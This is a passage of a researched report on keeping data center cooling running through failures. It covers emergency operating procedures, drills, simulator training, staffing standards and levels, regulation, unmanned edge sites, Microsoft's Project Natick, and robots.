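However, software failures are not always easy to reverse. Restoring DynamoDB's address did not clear the work that had piled up while it was missing, just as restarting a chiller does not immediately cool the water in the pipes. In both cases, staff had to reduce the load before the system could recover. Knowing how to do that may carry over between the two fields better than any particular repair.

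The largest difference from cooling is that one expert can remotely repair software in any number of data centers, so a cloud company can keep its scarcest skills in a small central team. At a cooling plant, a remote expert still needs someone on site who can find the right pump and switch it to manual control.

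## How do facility teams train for emergencies and manual operation?

Operators write emergency operating procedures (EOPs), which are instructions for tasks such as starting a chiller by hand, and rehearse them in drills. However, most of the drills that companies describe publicly test backup power and give staff little experience of running a cooling plant.

### An example procedure

Suppose a site has 1,000 kilowatts of heat and three chillers that can each remove 600. Chillers 1 and 2 are running, chiller 3 is on standby, and the AI is keeping the chilled water at 60°F (16°C). Chiller 2 stops. An EOP for the two technicians on shift might look like this:

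| Step | Action | Go on when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm at chiller 2's own panel that it has stopped. If the refrigerant alarm is on, stay out of the room. | The panel shows a fault |
| 2 | Call the on-call engineer and the chiller contractor. | The engineer has repeated the message back |
| 3 | Leave AI mode. Hold the water setpoint at 60°F. | The BMS screen shows "Local" |
| 4 | Check that the BMS rules are in control. | The BMS has sent chiller 3 a start command |
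| 5 | If chiller 3 has not started after two minutes, start its pumps and then the chiller from their own panels. | The compressor is running |
| 6 | Check that chiller 3's valves are open and chiller 2's are closed. Move them by hand if necessary, then retry step 5 if chiller 3 is still off. | Chiller 3's panel shows normal flow |
| 7 | If chiller 3 is not running ten minutes after the alarm, have the computing team shut down the servers on list A. | Server power has fallen by 400 kW |

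The first step guards against a false alarm. Starting a spare chiller unnecessarily does little harm, but shutting down servers unnecessarily is harmful. The team calls a contractor second because the contractor may be hours away and the site can cancel the visit if it isn't needed.

Leaving AI mode prevents the AI and the technicians from giving the plant conflicting commands. It also takes control away from software that may have little data on chiller failures. At this site, the BMS rules would normally start lowering the water temperature to 55°F (13°C), which would add load to the remaining chiller, so the technicians hold the current setpoint.

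Step 4 checks that the handover worked, because pressing a button doesn't prove it. The BMS should then start chiller 3 by itself. The two-minute limit keeps staff from waiting for a command that will never come, like the missing pump signal in Google's Dutch outage of July 2026.

A stopped chiller with open valves lets warm water through uncooled. If chillers 1 and 3 each deliver water at 60°F and the same amount passes through the stopped chiller 2 at 72°F (22°C), the mixture is 64°F (18°C). Chillers 1 and 3 would look normal, but the servers would get water that was too warm.

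The deadline in step 7 is based on the 400 kilowatts of heat that chiller 1 can't remove. If the site has the 20-cubic-meter tank from the earlier example, filled at 60°F, the tank can absorb that heat for about 18 minutes. Acting after ten minutes leaves the computing team about eight minutes to shut down the servers.

Someone has to decide in advance what goes on list A. After Hurricane Sandy cut power to Lower Manhattan in 2012, the data center operator Zayo had generator trouble and needed to reduce electrical load. According to ACHR News' *The Heat Is On, But the CRACs Are Off. Now What?* (2013), Zayo shut down part of the cooling, and the site soon overheated. Turning off servers would have reduced both the electrical load and the heat.

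The example omits the repair of chiller 2 because an EOP only stabilizes the site. Heslin advises keeping the physical work in an EOP to a minimum.

*Error-proof emergency communications for facility teams* (Weinschenk, 2025) describes the use of go/no-go checkpoints. People under threat can concentrate so hard on one task that they stop hearing alarms, and a checkpoint interrupts that focus. Repeating messages back also helps, because "got it" can mean either that a colleague heard an instruction or that they carried it out. Both practices come from crew resource management, a set of communication rules that NASA developed after fatal aviation accidents.

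Some real procedures are shorter. University of Iowa Health Care's *Failure of Chilled Water Telecommunications Backup Cooling Change Over in Pomerantz* has four steps: check the main pumps, turn on the backup pump, start the backup chiller, and reverse the process when the main supply returns. That suits a small system with one backup. A large plant also needs a general EOP that helps staff identify which machines have stopped. In an example from FacilitiesNet's *Specific Steps for Drafting Emergency Operating Procedures*, staff check all critical equipment after a power dip, then use a separate EOP to start whatever went offline. Microsoft's experience in Sydney suggests that the general EOP should also list which chillers to restart first.

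*Emergency Chilled Water Response* (Durham, 2014), a procedure from the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, describes what staff do during a longer repair. They ask building contacts to turn off unneeded equipment and lights and keep windows closed. If that isn't enough, they call suppliers of rental chillers in a set order. A data center would overheat long before a rental chiller arrived, but it might need one if its only spare chiller had to run for weeks.

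### Keeping procedures usable

FacilitiesNet's *Develop Site-Specific Emergency Operating Procedures For Critical Facilities* recommends that operators, designers and builders review each procedure twice, first as a plain description and then in technical detail. Staff should then check it against the installed, powered equipment and walk the responsible operator through every step. They should review it at least once a year and whenever the equipment changes.

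Mission Critical Magazine's *Schedule Your Emergencies* suggests illustrating emergency procedures with close-up photographs of the actual controls, keeping waterproof paper copies, and posting notices near the equipment that say where to find them. It also gives a cautionary example, a composite of several events, in which the procedures were written 22 years earlier for equipment the site has since replaced, and the one electrician who knows what to do has left for the weekend.

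According to Uptime Institute's *Effective EOPs* (2024), many operators do not keep their emergency operating procedures (EOPs) up to date and within reach, and some EOPs are too vague or too detailed to use in an emergency.

### Procedures drafted by AI

Software could speed up the writing of emergency operating procedures (EOPs). Donnellan and colleagues found that in Uptime's 2025 and 2026 annual surveys, 55% of operators each year would let AI write procedures, far more than would let it choose setpoints. Weinschenk suspects that operators wrongly see procedure writing as office work. An AI that writes an EOP still affects the chillers, because people follow its instructions.

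A language model tends to produce steps that suit most sites. In the example above, it would probably include starting the standby chiller but might leave out holding the setpoint at 60°F. That step matters only where the AI runs the water warmer than the local rules do. A reviewer can easily miss the omission because every step listed looks correct.

Weinschenk illustrates the danger with a 2017 outage at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. One of GitLab's automation tools could seem to hang before it returned a result, and the procedure didn't explain this. Staff assumed the tool had failed, tried to fix the problem by hand and accidentally deleted the main database. The case predates today's language models, so it shows the harm a missing detail can do but not how often AI would miss one.

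Models have also improved since Weinschenk wrote in September 2025. A model with access to the site's drawings, equipment manuals and past incident reports could include many local details, but not those that nobody has written down, such as a valve that sticks or the staff's nickname for chiller 3.

Smolaks advises that an experienced manager review every AI-drafted procedure. Weinschenk doubts that AI saves much time if that review is done properly. Staff can also lose some training when AI drafts the procedures, because writing one teaches new employees how the systems interact, and testing it at the equipment refreshes senior employees' skills. A sensible compromise is to let AI write the first draft, then have a new technician and an experienced one test it together in the plant.

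### Practice without risking an outage

The cheapest exercise is a talk-through, in which the team discusses how to handle an imagined failure. Heslin recommends including the computing and management teams, since the response to a real emergency may depend on whether anyone can approve the purchase of a replacement part at night. JLL's *How to train data center facilities teams for emergencies* describes a computer-based version. When an alarm goes off, the trainee silences it in a simulated BMS, opens the log and works through the response. If the trainee chooses a wrong step, the software shows why it is wrong.

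In a walk-through, staff go to the equipment and point to each control without touching it. They learn how long the route takes and whether the equipment room is locked, which a tabletop exercise can't show them. In University of Iowa Health Care's *Failure of Operating Rooms Chilled Water Backup Cooling Change Over*, for example, staff check pumps in a basement and then change valves on the seventh floor.

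In an example from JLL, moving a breaker takes two people but only one technician is on site, so the technician practices with a security guard. This is better than discovering the need for a second person during an outage, but one rehearsal doesn't qualify a guard to work near high-current equipment. Mission Critical Magazine warns that nobody should attempt a task in a crisis without being trained to do it.

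Routine maintenance gives staff a chance for hands-on practice, but many sites waste it. Outside engineers often switch equipment to its bypass while the site's staff are elsewhere. The staff could instead make the switch themselves while the engineer watches, checking their written procedure as they go.

Planned periods without AI control give staff practice only in steps 3 and 4 of the example, since the BMS does the rest.

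Chiller rotation is a good opportunity to practice steps 5 and 6. Plants commonly swap their running and standby chillers to even out wear, and the BMS can do it automatically. If a site swaps chillers weekly and technicians do it by hand, a team of twelve gets 52 manual starts a year, or about four each. This adds no extra chiller starts, and if someone makes a mistake, the chiller that was already running can keep going.

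Because this kind of practice is predictable, it teaches technicians to start a chiller but not to find out why one won't start. A supervisor could occasionally close a valve on the standby unit beforehand and let the technician find the problem. No operator appears to have published a schedule for practicing manual cooling or for running without AI.

### Live drills

In a live drill, staff cause a real failure in a working facility. The most common kind is a pull-the-plug test, which cuts grid power to see whether the backup systems take over. It can find faults that partial tests miss. Mission Critical Magazine describes sites where the generator started in every monthly test, but the tests never included the switch that connects it to the building, and that switch did not move during a real power failure.

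Managers have an understandable reason to avoid these tests. A test that goes wrong can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, and the managers may be blamed. Participants in a roundtable summarized in Uptime Institute's *Engine-generator maintenance procedures* said they were frustrated by this resistance.

Vantage's *Pulling the plug* (2017) describes how the company limited the risk of cutting grid power to its whole campus in Santa Clara, California. It brought in extra staff and stationed small teams at every electrical switch and key cooling component. Each team knew how many seconds its equipment had to respond and, if it didn't, how to force the switch by hand or back out. Nearly 30 generators started. One breaker failed and one generator had a problem, but spare equipment covered both and customers' servers kept running.

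The extra staff made the test safer, but it couldn't show how well an ordinary night shift would cope, because that shift can't put a team at every switch. To find out, an operator would need to run the drill with normal staffing and have observers step in only if the drill neared a temperature or time limit.

Meta runs larger drills, in which it completely shuts down and restarts a region, a group of data center buildings that share power and network connections. It began these drills in 2022, when a European site faced possible orders from the grid to cut its power use. Meta (2023) reports that in the first version of the test, the software managing the shutdown reacted to its own shutdown signal and stopped before finishing.

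Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes a harder drill that cuts a region's power without warning. Engineers started with regions not yet in service and copies of working ones, then moved to small working regions and finally to large ones. They decided beforehand to tolerate brief service errors but not lost data or permanent damage to the cooling and electrical equipment. They took no protective action before the power cut and waited about as long as a real response takes before isolating the region.

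These drills mainly test computing services, but a cooling team could use the same approach. The team might first stop one chiller on a cool day with two spares ready, then stop one on a warm day with one spare. The stopped chiller would restart automatically if the water reached an agreed temperature.

### How often sites drill, and whether it helps

Published frequencies are mostly about power:

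| Source | Exercise | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime Institute's 2023 survey | Pull-the-plug test | Over 70% of organizations do it, about 95% of them at least yearly |
| Gillick, on one financial company | Restarting a site from a complete loss of power | Yearly at every data center |
| Meta | Shutting down and restarting a region | "Regularly" |
| Langer, on Equinix | Tests of battery units and generators | "On a regular basis" |
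| Mission Critical Magazine (advice) | Training on key systems | Monthly, with the most critical repeated yearly |

The survey result, from Uptime Institute's *Are utility companies needed for pull-the-plug testing?* (2023), means that roughly two-thirds of organizations cut their own power at least once a year. The financial company appears in Gillick's *Training Helps Mitigate Risk During Critical Facilities Failures*, and the Equinix statement in Langer's *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026* (2026). Mission Critical Magazine's *The Greatest Risks for Critical Facilities Are Often Ignored* recommends the monthly training and testing team members separately or in pairs on each shift.

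A yearly drill may be enough to test a switch, but it may not keep operators in practice, because unused skills can fade within months. If a site has four shift teams and each yearly drill includes only the team on duty, each team takes part about once every four years.

There is good evidence that live drills find faulty equipment and software, as they did at Vantage and Meta, but much weaker evidence that they help people end outages sooner. Vantage nearly halved the time its buildings took to switch to generators, and a drill confirmed the improvement, but it came from changing the timing of the switching equipment rather than from faster staff.

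Heslin reports that in 2017, members of Uptime's operator network, which emphasizes procedures, were half as likely as other respondents to have had downtime in the previous year. Companies that pay to join such a network may also spend more on equipment and staff, so procedures and rehearsals may explain only part of the difference. The comparison also covers only whether respondents had downtime, not how long it lasted.

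Gillick writes that continuous training "helps mitigate 75 percent of failures attributable to human error" but gives no source for the number, and his firm sells services to develop and check emergency operating procedures. Companies probably have better data. SiliconANGLE (2016) reported that Facebook's team timed itself on every task in its drills and kept finding surprises. Comparing the same staff's times across repeated drills and in real outages would show whether practice helped.

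### Simulators and digital twins for people

Gillick suggests computer simulation for owners who won't risk a live drill. An instructor could, for example, have trainees respond to a simulated failure of the building management system and two chillers on the hottest day of the year.

Engineers already test AI controllers on digital twins that model much of the water, air and machinery. To train people, a twin also needs the controls they would use, including each chiller's panel, the "hand" settings on the pumps, and the rules that stop a machine from starting. Technicians who trained on a twin without the hot-water lockout that blocked the restarts in Sydney would wrongly learn that they could take their time.

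The twin must also keep the true state of the plant separate from what the sensors show. An instructor can then change one without the other:

| Fault the instructor adds | What the trainee sees | What the trainee should do |
|---|---|---|
| Pump start signal missing | Chillers have power but shut down | Check the flow, then switch the pumps to "hand" |
| Temperature sensor stuck at 75°F (24°C) | Normal reading while other sensors rise | Compare sensors and ignore the stuck one |
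| Valve open on a stopped chiller | Working chillers look normal, but the shared water is too warm | Find the valve and close it |
| AI connection lost and BMS frozen | No new commands or alarms | Leave the machines running and watch their panels |

The last fault tests whether a trainee can avoid doing too much. If the controls have failed but the chillers and pumps are still running on their last settings, restarting everything could interrupt the cooling.

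Time alone is a bad way to score trainees. Suppose one trainee restarts the cooling in six minutes but leaves the failed chiller's valves open, so the water stays 4°F (2°C) too warm, while another takes nine minutes and closes them. A fairer score would combine the highest temperature the servers reached, the time to a correct diagnosis, any unsafe actions, and communication, which Weinschenk recommends assessing in drills.

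Commercial training of this kind exists, but the public claims about it are limited. EON Reality says its immersive course, *Cooling Water System Failure Response*, helps staff identify and fix cooling failures quickly. The course's core standards include some for wind turbines, medical equipment and aviation "when applicable", which suggests that much of the material is generic. JLL describes virtual reality headsets that let trainees explore a model of their own site, but says businesses have not yet widely adopted them.

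BGIS, a facilities management company, advises clients to set measurable goals for drills, such as responding to critical alerts 20% faster within six months. In its own success story, the company makes only the marketing claim that clients have seen "increased data center operational stability", without a figure or comparison.

To measure how much technicians learn from a simulator, an operator could train half of them on it and then give everyone the same unfamiliar fault on real standby equipment. Repeating the test six months later would show how much they remembered. We found no results from such a test for data center cooling.

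### Should technicians have to requalify like pilots?

Regulators require this practice in some professions. In the US, airline captains generally have to return to a simulator once or twice a year, and nuclear plant operators must pass a yearly operating test, normally in a simulator of their own control room. Those who fail must retrain before they return to normal duty.

The comparison with aviation is only partly fair to data centers. A pilot can't switch off an aircraft in flight, but a cooling team can usually protect the equipment by shutting down servers. The resulting outage is expensive but rarely endangers anyone, with exceptions such as the London hospital failures of 2022. Airlines can also share simulators more easily, because one model of a Boeing 747-400 can serve pilots from many companies, while most cooling plants differ from one another.

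We found no published cost for a data center requalification program, so we assume one costs a site $150,000 a year for an instructor, upkeep of the digital twin, and cover for technicians in training. In the 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 47% of organizations had had an outage in the previous three years, and 27% of those rated their worst one significant, serious or severe. So about 13% of organizations had an outage that bad in three years, or roughly 4% a year.

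If each of those outages cost $1 million, the average organization would lose about $42,000 a year. Only 19% of the 77 respondents who estimated a cost put it above $1 million, though a few very expensive outages could raise the average. Training could prevent only some of the loss, and cooling was the primary cause of only about one in eight outages. A full simulator program would therefore be hard to justify on cost alone for a typical single site.

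A simulator is easier to justify for a company with fifty nearly identical halls, which could share one, or for a hospital or payment system whose failure harms people outside the organization. An ordinary site would do better to start with walk-throughs on every shift and practice in switching between chillers by hand, which require little more than the technicians' time.

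## How many trained people must be on site, and can a site run with none?

Technicians can practice manual operation only if a site has enough of them for some to train while others run the plant. No standard or law sets one staffing level for every data center. Uptime Institute recommends at least one or two qualified operators at all hours for the most critical sites (Van Loo, 2015, *Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations*). Many small sites have no one on site and depend on spare equipment, remote monitoring and technicians who drive out when something breaks.

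### What the standards ask for

Uptime Institute grades data centers from Tier I, where one failure can stop the site, to Tier IV, where no single equipment failure should. Its *Data Center Site Infrastructure Tier Standard* (2010) describes staffing levels that rise with the Tier. The lowest is one employee or contractor who oversees the facility, possibly part time. The higher levels are a weekday shift, one qualified person around the clock, and two qualified people around the clock.

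The same document lists trade licenses, training in the site's emergency procedures, attendance records, and a program to requalify designated staff. Accepted training methods include classes, demonstrations, and shift drills. Under the more demanding requirements, technicians must qualify both individually and as a shift team, which would help in a failure where one person reads out the steps and another works the valves.

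Uptime Institute's Management and Operations (M&O) review is for sites without a Tier rating. Uptime Institute asks for enough qualified people, who can be employees, contractors or both, but sets no number. The current version of the review assesses seven areas, including emergency preparedness, according to Uptime Institute's *Uptime Launches Enhanced M&O Stamp of Approval*.

The other main standards are less specific about staffing. BICSI, an association for communications and data center professionals, publishes ANSI/BICSI 009, which covers routine, maintenance and emergency procedures. According to BICSI (2024), the current edition includes a framework for operating policies and practices and draws on experience from sites of every size.

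CENELEC's *Information technology* (2026) is the new edition of EN 50600-3-1, the European standard for running data centers. To conform, an operator needs a strategy, a management structure, and procedures for work such as daily operations and incidents. Managing people is out of scope, although the standard has a short clause on human resources. The previous edition, which the Slovenian standards institute SIST (2016) also published, excluded managing people too but included the note "Be aware of the required specific DC people skills."

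TIA-942, from the Telecommunications Industry Association, is mainly a design standard. It defines how a data center should be "built and configured", with four ratings for resilience (TIA, 2024). The training company EPI wrote a separate operations standard because, according to its *DCOS Standard*, good equipment loses much of its value without good processes and maintenance.

| Standard | People on shift | Qualifications | Training records | Drills |
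|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime Tier Standard (2010) | From part-time oversight to two people at all hours | Licenses, site training, requalification | Schedule, lesson plans, attendance | One accepted form of training |
| Uptime M&O review | Enough for the work, no number | Experience and skills for each job | Documented program | Emergency preparedness assessed |
| ANSI/BICSI 009 | Not stated publicly | Not stated publicly | Not stated publicly | Not stated publicly |
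| EN 50600-3-1 (2026) | No number in its conformance list | People management out of scope | Not in its conformance list | Not in its conformance list |
| TIA-942 | Mainly a design standard | Mainly a design standard | Mainly a design standard | Mainly a design standard |

All five are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires one. Insurers can also encourage operators to follow them. In Mission Critical Magazine's *The Uptime Institute Develops Management & Operations Stamp of Approval*, a manager at the insurer CNA says clients with the stamp may pay lower premiums.

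Uptime's 2010 standard comes closest to requiring proof that staff can run the plant without automation. It calls for formal policies under which site staff carry out all infrastructure operations, including in emergencies. It also calls for written automation sequences to be available, so people can look up what the controls were supposed to do. But a site could meet these requirements without ever testing whether a shift can run the chillers with the building management system (BMS) switched off. The public descriptions of the other standards don't mention such a test either.

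A requirement for constant staffing may not require anyone to be near the equipment. The German certifier TÜV NORD has four levels of data center certification. The lower two allow fault messages from the power system to go to an on-call service, while the upper two require them to reach a "permanently manned location", which could be a control room in another city.

### What individual certificates test

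Some certificates for individuals are licenses that the law requires for hazardous work. In the United States, for example, technicians need a federal certificate before they open a chiller's refrigerant circuit. The exam covers safe refrigerant handling and leak prevention, so passing it doesn't show that someone can restore cooling to an overheating hall.

Industry certificates cover general knowledge. Uptime offers an Accredited Operations Specialist course for people who run data centers and an Accredited Tier Designer course for those who design them. BICSI bases its Data Center Design Consultant credential on its design standard, not on ANSI/BICSI 009, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Updated BICSI Data Center Standard Prescribes Design and Implementation Best Practices*. A general course can explain why a chiller needs water flow before it starts, but not where a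 particular site's valves are or which ones tend to stick.

The staff assessment in Uptime's revised M&O review measures confidence as well as competence, which is sensible because a technician who is wrong but certain is probably less likely to check before acting than one who is unsure. But the assessment still covers only what people know and believe, so a timed restart of standby equipment would be better evidence that they can do the work.

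### Binding rules in the EU, the UK and Singapore

Governments have begun to regulate the resilience of data centers, but mostly as part of cybersecurity. The EU's NIS2 directive covers companies that sell data center services. Under a 2024 implementing regulation, these companies must protect their systems against failures of supporting utilities, including electricity, ventilation and air conditioning. They must also monitor environmental conditions and report readings outside set limits to competent personnel. The regulation doesn't require those personnel to be in the building.

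Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial companies to test their continuity plans at least once a year and manage the risks from technology suppliers. A bank could therefore demand evidence of staffing and drills from its data center, but the act doesn't set a minimum number of people per shift.

The UK government classed data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024 and introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. As introduced, the bill would regulate sites of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if they serve only their owner. Operators would have to manage risks and report serious incidents.

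Singapore issued voluntary guidelines for data centers in February 2025, after the 2023 cooling failure at Equinix. The government has also announced plans for a Digital Infrastructure Act with binding duties.

None of these measures appears to set a minimum number of technicians or require a test of manual operation. Workplace safety law can have more effect on how many people a shift needs. US rules, for example, require an attendant outside certain hazardous confined spaces while someone works inside, so a technician working alone can't legally enter one, even to reach a valve that needs closing.

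### Filling one post around the clock

Staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each (168 ÷ 40), before allowing for vacation, illness and training. Van Loo recommends dividing the hours a site has to cover by the hours each person is actually available for work.

Suppose an employee is paid for 2,080 hours a year, takes 30 days of vacation, holidays and sick leave, and spends 15 days in training. At eight hours a day, that leaves 1,720 hours for shifts:

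| | One person at all times | Two people at all times |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to cover in a year | 8,760 | 17,520 |
| Staff needed with no absences | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Staff needed at 1,720 hours each | 5.1 | 10.2 |

This agrees well with Mission Critical Magazine's *Revealing the Myth of Single Person Continuous Shift Coverage*, which recommends at least ten shift engineers for a critical site, plus managers and coordinators. In its sample rota, six people work five shifts a week and three work four. That makes 42 shifts, exactly enough for two people on each of the week's 21 eight-hour shifts.

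The tenth engineer covers the other nine's absences. With the same 45 days away, that person works about 215 shifts a year, or about 24 for each colleague. Vacation and sickness could easily use up all 24, leaving no cover for training. A manager who wants regular drills may need an eleventh engineer, even though ten appear to fill the rota.

One vacancy would strain a team of ten, because the other nine would each have to work about 1,950 hours, 13% more than planned. Van Loo advises keeping overtime below 10% and describes a data center whose well-qualified staff showed signs of fatigue because they worked far more overtime than that.

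Longer shifts mean fewer handovers but more fatigue. Employers can limit night shifts, which have a higher risk of injury, to eight hours. Uptime Institute notes that in the United States, workers whose weekly hours fall as a result may lose health coverage.

### Is one person enough?

Mission Critical Magazine argues that one person can't safely do most of the work. Electrical switching, work at heights and work in confined spaces all need two people. With two, one can also read the procedure while the other carries it out, so they are less likely to miss or repeat a step. When something goes wrong, a technician alone may be able to do little more than call for help, and may make the problem worse by acting before help arrives.

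If each employee costs $100,000 a year, staffing a second post costs about $500,000 a year. By the earlier estimate, the average organization loses about $42,000 a year to significant, serious or severe outages, so avoiding outages would not pay for the post at a typical site. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because many of the organizations behind the estimate already had people on shift, and their outages might have cost more without them.

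Mission Critical Magazine expects some sites to recover the cost of a larger team by having it do maintenance that contractors did before. This is plausible, since technicians have spare time on quiet shifts. The work would also give them more practice with the equipment. But training them takes time, and some repairs would still need the manufacturer.

The magazine says a weekday shift of five to seven people is enough for a company that can tolerate occasional interruptions. That shift covers about 40 of the week's 168 hours, so if failures are equally likely at any hour, as the magazine says, about three-quarters will happen when nobody is on site. Maintenance mistakes are an exception because they happen when people are working.

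The number of people on shift can also overstate how many can operate the equipment. Van Loo describes a data center with two or three people present at all hours, but only two people in the entire workforce were qualified to operate the equipment. The others mainly had jobs in less critical areas. When they found a problem on a round, they had to call someone in, much as would happen at an empty site.

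Inadequate qualifications seem to be a more common weakness than low staffing. In Uptime's assessments, 7% of data centers had too few people, but twice as many had staff who were not adequately qualified. These sites had asked for an assessment, so the industry as a whole may do worse. Procedures can also be a problem, as in Sydney, where Microsoft's three-person night team had a poor restart order.

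### A shortage of trained people

Operators are finding it harder to fill these posts. In Uptime's 2026 survey, Donnellan and colleagues found that 53% had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier. A third had trouble keeping staff. Of the organizations surveyed, 28% had lost staff to competitors and 10% to other industries.

| Area | Operators reporting a skills gap, 2026 |
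|---|---|
| Electrical | 38% |
| Junior and mid-level operations | 38% |
| Operations management | 35% |
| Mechanical | 34% |

These are shares of organizations, not of jobs, so a company with one empty post counts the same as a company with fifty. The trend in electrical work is clearer, because the share reporting a gap has risen by 13 percentage points since 2023. Donnellan and colleagues connect this rise to the construction of very large data centers, which need electricians when many regions are already short of them.

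AI control of cooling does little to relieve the largest staffing shortages, because it adjusts setpoints but doesn't maintain switchgear, escort contractors or replace pumps. It could let an experienced engineer supervise more plants, which would help with the shortage in operations management. It may also reduce the routine work that junior technicians learn from, and an operator that hires fewer of them now could have trouble finding senior engineers later.

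Companies could also recruit more widely. Nearly three-quarters of respondents said women made up about 10% or less of their data center staff. Donnellan and colleagues suggest working with trade schools and community colleges, and note that formal mentoring programs have grown little.

### Sites with nobody there

Edge data centers are small facilities close to their users, sometimes only a few racks beside a telephone exchange or a factory. They are common enough that TIA has added its edge requirements to the main standard, according to Accuris' *TIA-942 Revision C of Data Center Infrastructure Standard*. A company with 200 such sites would need about 1,000 people to keep one person at each site at all times, which would make most of the sites uneconomic.

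Operators therefore use spare equipment to gain time. Suppose each of the 200 sites has two cooling units, either of which can carry the load, and each unit fails once in five years on average. The company will see about 80 failures a year. If a technician repairs the unit within four hours, the second unit will almost never fail in the meantime:

| Cause of a complete loss of cooling | Expected across 200 sites |
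|---|---|
| Second unit fails during a 4-hour repair | Once in about 140 years |
| Second unit fails during a 3-day repair | Once in about 8 years |
| One fault in 100 stops both units | About 8 times in 10 years |

Even slow repairs cause few outages as long as the two units fail independently. Faults that stop both, such as a bad command or a loss of power, are a much greater danger. A third unit on the same controls would hardly help. Giving each unit its own controller and power supply would help more, as would having the servers shut down automatically when they get too hot.

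Many edge sites can tolerate an occasional shutdown because another site can take over the work. A factory that runs its production line from local servers has no such backup, so it may want someone in the building who can at least reset a unit while an engineer gives instructions by phone.

### Large sites that call people in

Some larger data centers also rely on off-site technicians. Van Loo describes one where technicians did maintenance two or three days a week and nobody made daily rounds. Security guards watched the alarms and called a technician when one went off. The owner counted on redundant equipment to keep the site running until the technician arrived.

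The ride-through times calculated earlier show how risky this is. In a 1-megawatt room, a 20-cubic-meter tank of cold water lasts about 11 minutes after a complete loss of cooling, so a technician who lives 45 minutes away can't help in time. If 80% of the cooling still works, the tank lasts about 56 minutes. The technician would arrive with about 11 minutes left, or less if the guard took a few minutes to report the alarm.

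A remote operations center shortens the first part of the response because its staff can recognize a serious alarm and start a spare chiller at once. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes ten staff, so a center that watches fifty sites needs ten people, while staffing each site the same way would take 500.

The center works best when only one site has a problem at a time. Suppose a heatwave causes faults at eight sites in one afternoon, and the company has four technicians in the region who need three hours per visit, including travel. Four of the sites will wait three hours before a technician sets out for them. Such clusters do happen. On the day of London's record heat in 2022, cooling failed at Google and Oracle data centers and at two hospital data centers.

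The center also depends on its network link. If the fault that stops the cooling also cuts the link, the remote staff can't see or control the site. A second link over a different network reduces this risk, as long as the two don't share a cable, a power supply or a login system.

Van Loo concedes that a highly automated building may correct a single fault by itself, but warns that single faults often cascade until a person has to step in. Uptime's incident database includes "saves", which are problems that were stopped before they caused an outage. Staff accounted for 42% of these saves, through proper maintenance or by detecting problems on site, and redundant equipment accounted for 38%.

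These figures support having skilled people, but are weaker evidence for having them on site at night. Visiting technicians could do some of the maintenance in that 42%, and the figures date from 2015 or earlier, when sensors and remote monitoring were less capable. Uptime Institute's *Statistical Support for 24x7 Coverage* calls constant coverage the best way to avoid incidents that lead to downtime, but says skills and procedures matter just as much.

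### Microsoft's sealed data center under the sea

Project Natick was Microsoft's test of a data center that nobody could enter. In 2018, the company placed a sealed steel cylinder containing servers and dry nitrogen on the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, 117 feet (36 meters) down. Seawater flowing through heat exchangers carried away the heat. Microsoft raised the cylinder in 2020 and compared its servers with a group on land.

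| | Under water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 855 | 135 |
| Failures | 6 | 8 |
| Share that failed | 0.7% | 5.9% |

The failure rate on land was about eight times the underwater rate. There were so few failures that the true ratio is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 24. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Microsoft's researchers suspected that nitrogen had helped because it is less corrosive than ordinary air, and that the absence of people had helped because no one could bump the components. The trial changed both at once, along with the temperature and humidity, so it can't show how much each contributed. An operator who only kept people out of an ordinary data center would get just part of the benefit, if any.

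The result is also weak evidence about whether a cooling plant can run without staff. Natick had no cooling towers or chillers that someone might have to restart, and the cold sea was always available to absorb its heat. Failed servers stayed in place, which is acceptable when only 6 of 855 fail in two years, but a failed chilled water pump has to be repaired sooner than that.

Microsoft said in 2024 that it was no longer operating or building underwater data centers, though it planned to apply the lessons elsewhere. The sealed design may be most useful for small edge sites, where an operator could install a few extra servers and replace the whole unit after several years.

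### What robots can do

Robots could reduce how often people need to visit a site, but the publicly known examples do narrow jobs. Novva, a data center company in Utah, has used a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot to patrol its halls and take temperature readings. Alibaba has built a robot that replaces failed hard drives.

A patrol robot can read a gauge or photograph a leak more often than a person would, but its value depends on what it can detect. A technician on a round might smell overheated insulation, hear a worn bearing and ask a contractor why a valve is closed. A robot needs suitable sensors to detect the smell and the sound, and a person to contact about the valve.

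Replacing a drive is relatively easy to automate because drives have standard sizes and slide out of the front of a server. Cooling plants are less uniform. A technician replacing a pump bearing has to isolate the pump, drain it, take it apart and align the new parts, often in a cramped room. No operator is publicly known to use a robot for this work or for restarting a chiller from its panel.

Electric valves and remote starters usually cost less than robots for simple remote tasks such as opening a valve, but they add parts that can fail and that an attacker could reach. Uptime Institute predicted in January 2026 that AI automation in data centers would move from pilots into daily operations, with humans still in the loop for now.

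### When fewer people make sense

Operators have reasons besides cost to keep on-site teams small. People cause some outages, as contractors and staff did in Singapore and Aurora, and they have fewer chances to do so when fewer of them enter the site. Qualified candidates are also scarce. A central team that handles fifty sites sees far more failures than a technician at one site, so its members may become better at diagnosis.

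But a company that removes its own staff still needs someone to do the physical work. Contractors who come only for repairs know the make of chiller but may not know the site. During a regional heatwave or power failure, they may have several customers calling at once. A contract may guarantee a response time and set a penalty for missing it, but the servers can still overheat if the contractors are late.

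Whether a site can run without staff therefore depends mostly on what happens to its workload when it fails. An edge site is a good candidate if it has independent cooling units and a nearby site can take over its workload, but a hospital's data center or a large hall with one shared chilled water plant is a poor one.

Removing the last person also makes more difference than removing any of the others. Going from three technicians to two slows the work and limits what they can do at once, but with nobody on site, no hands-on work can start until someone drives there.
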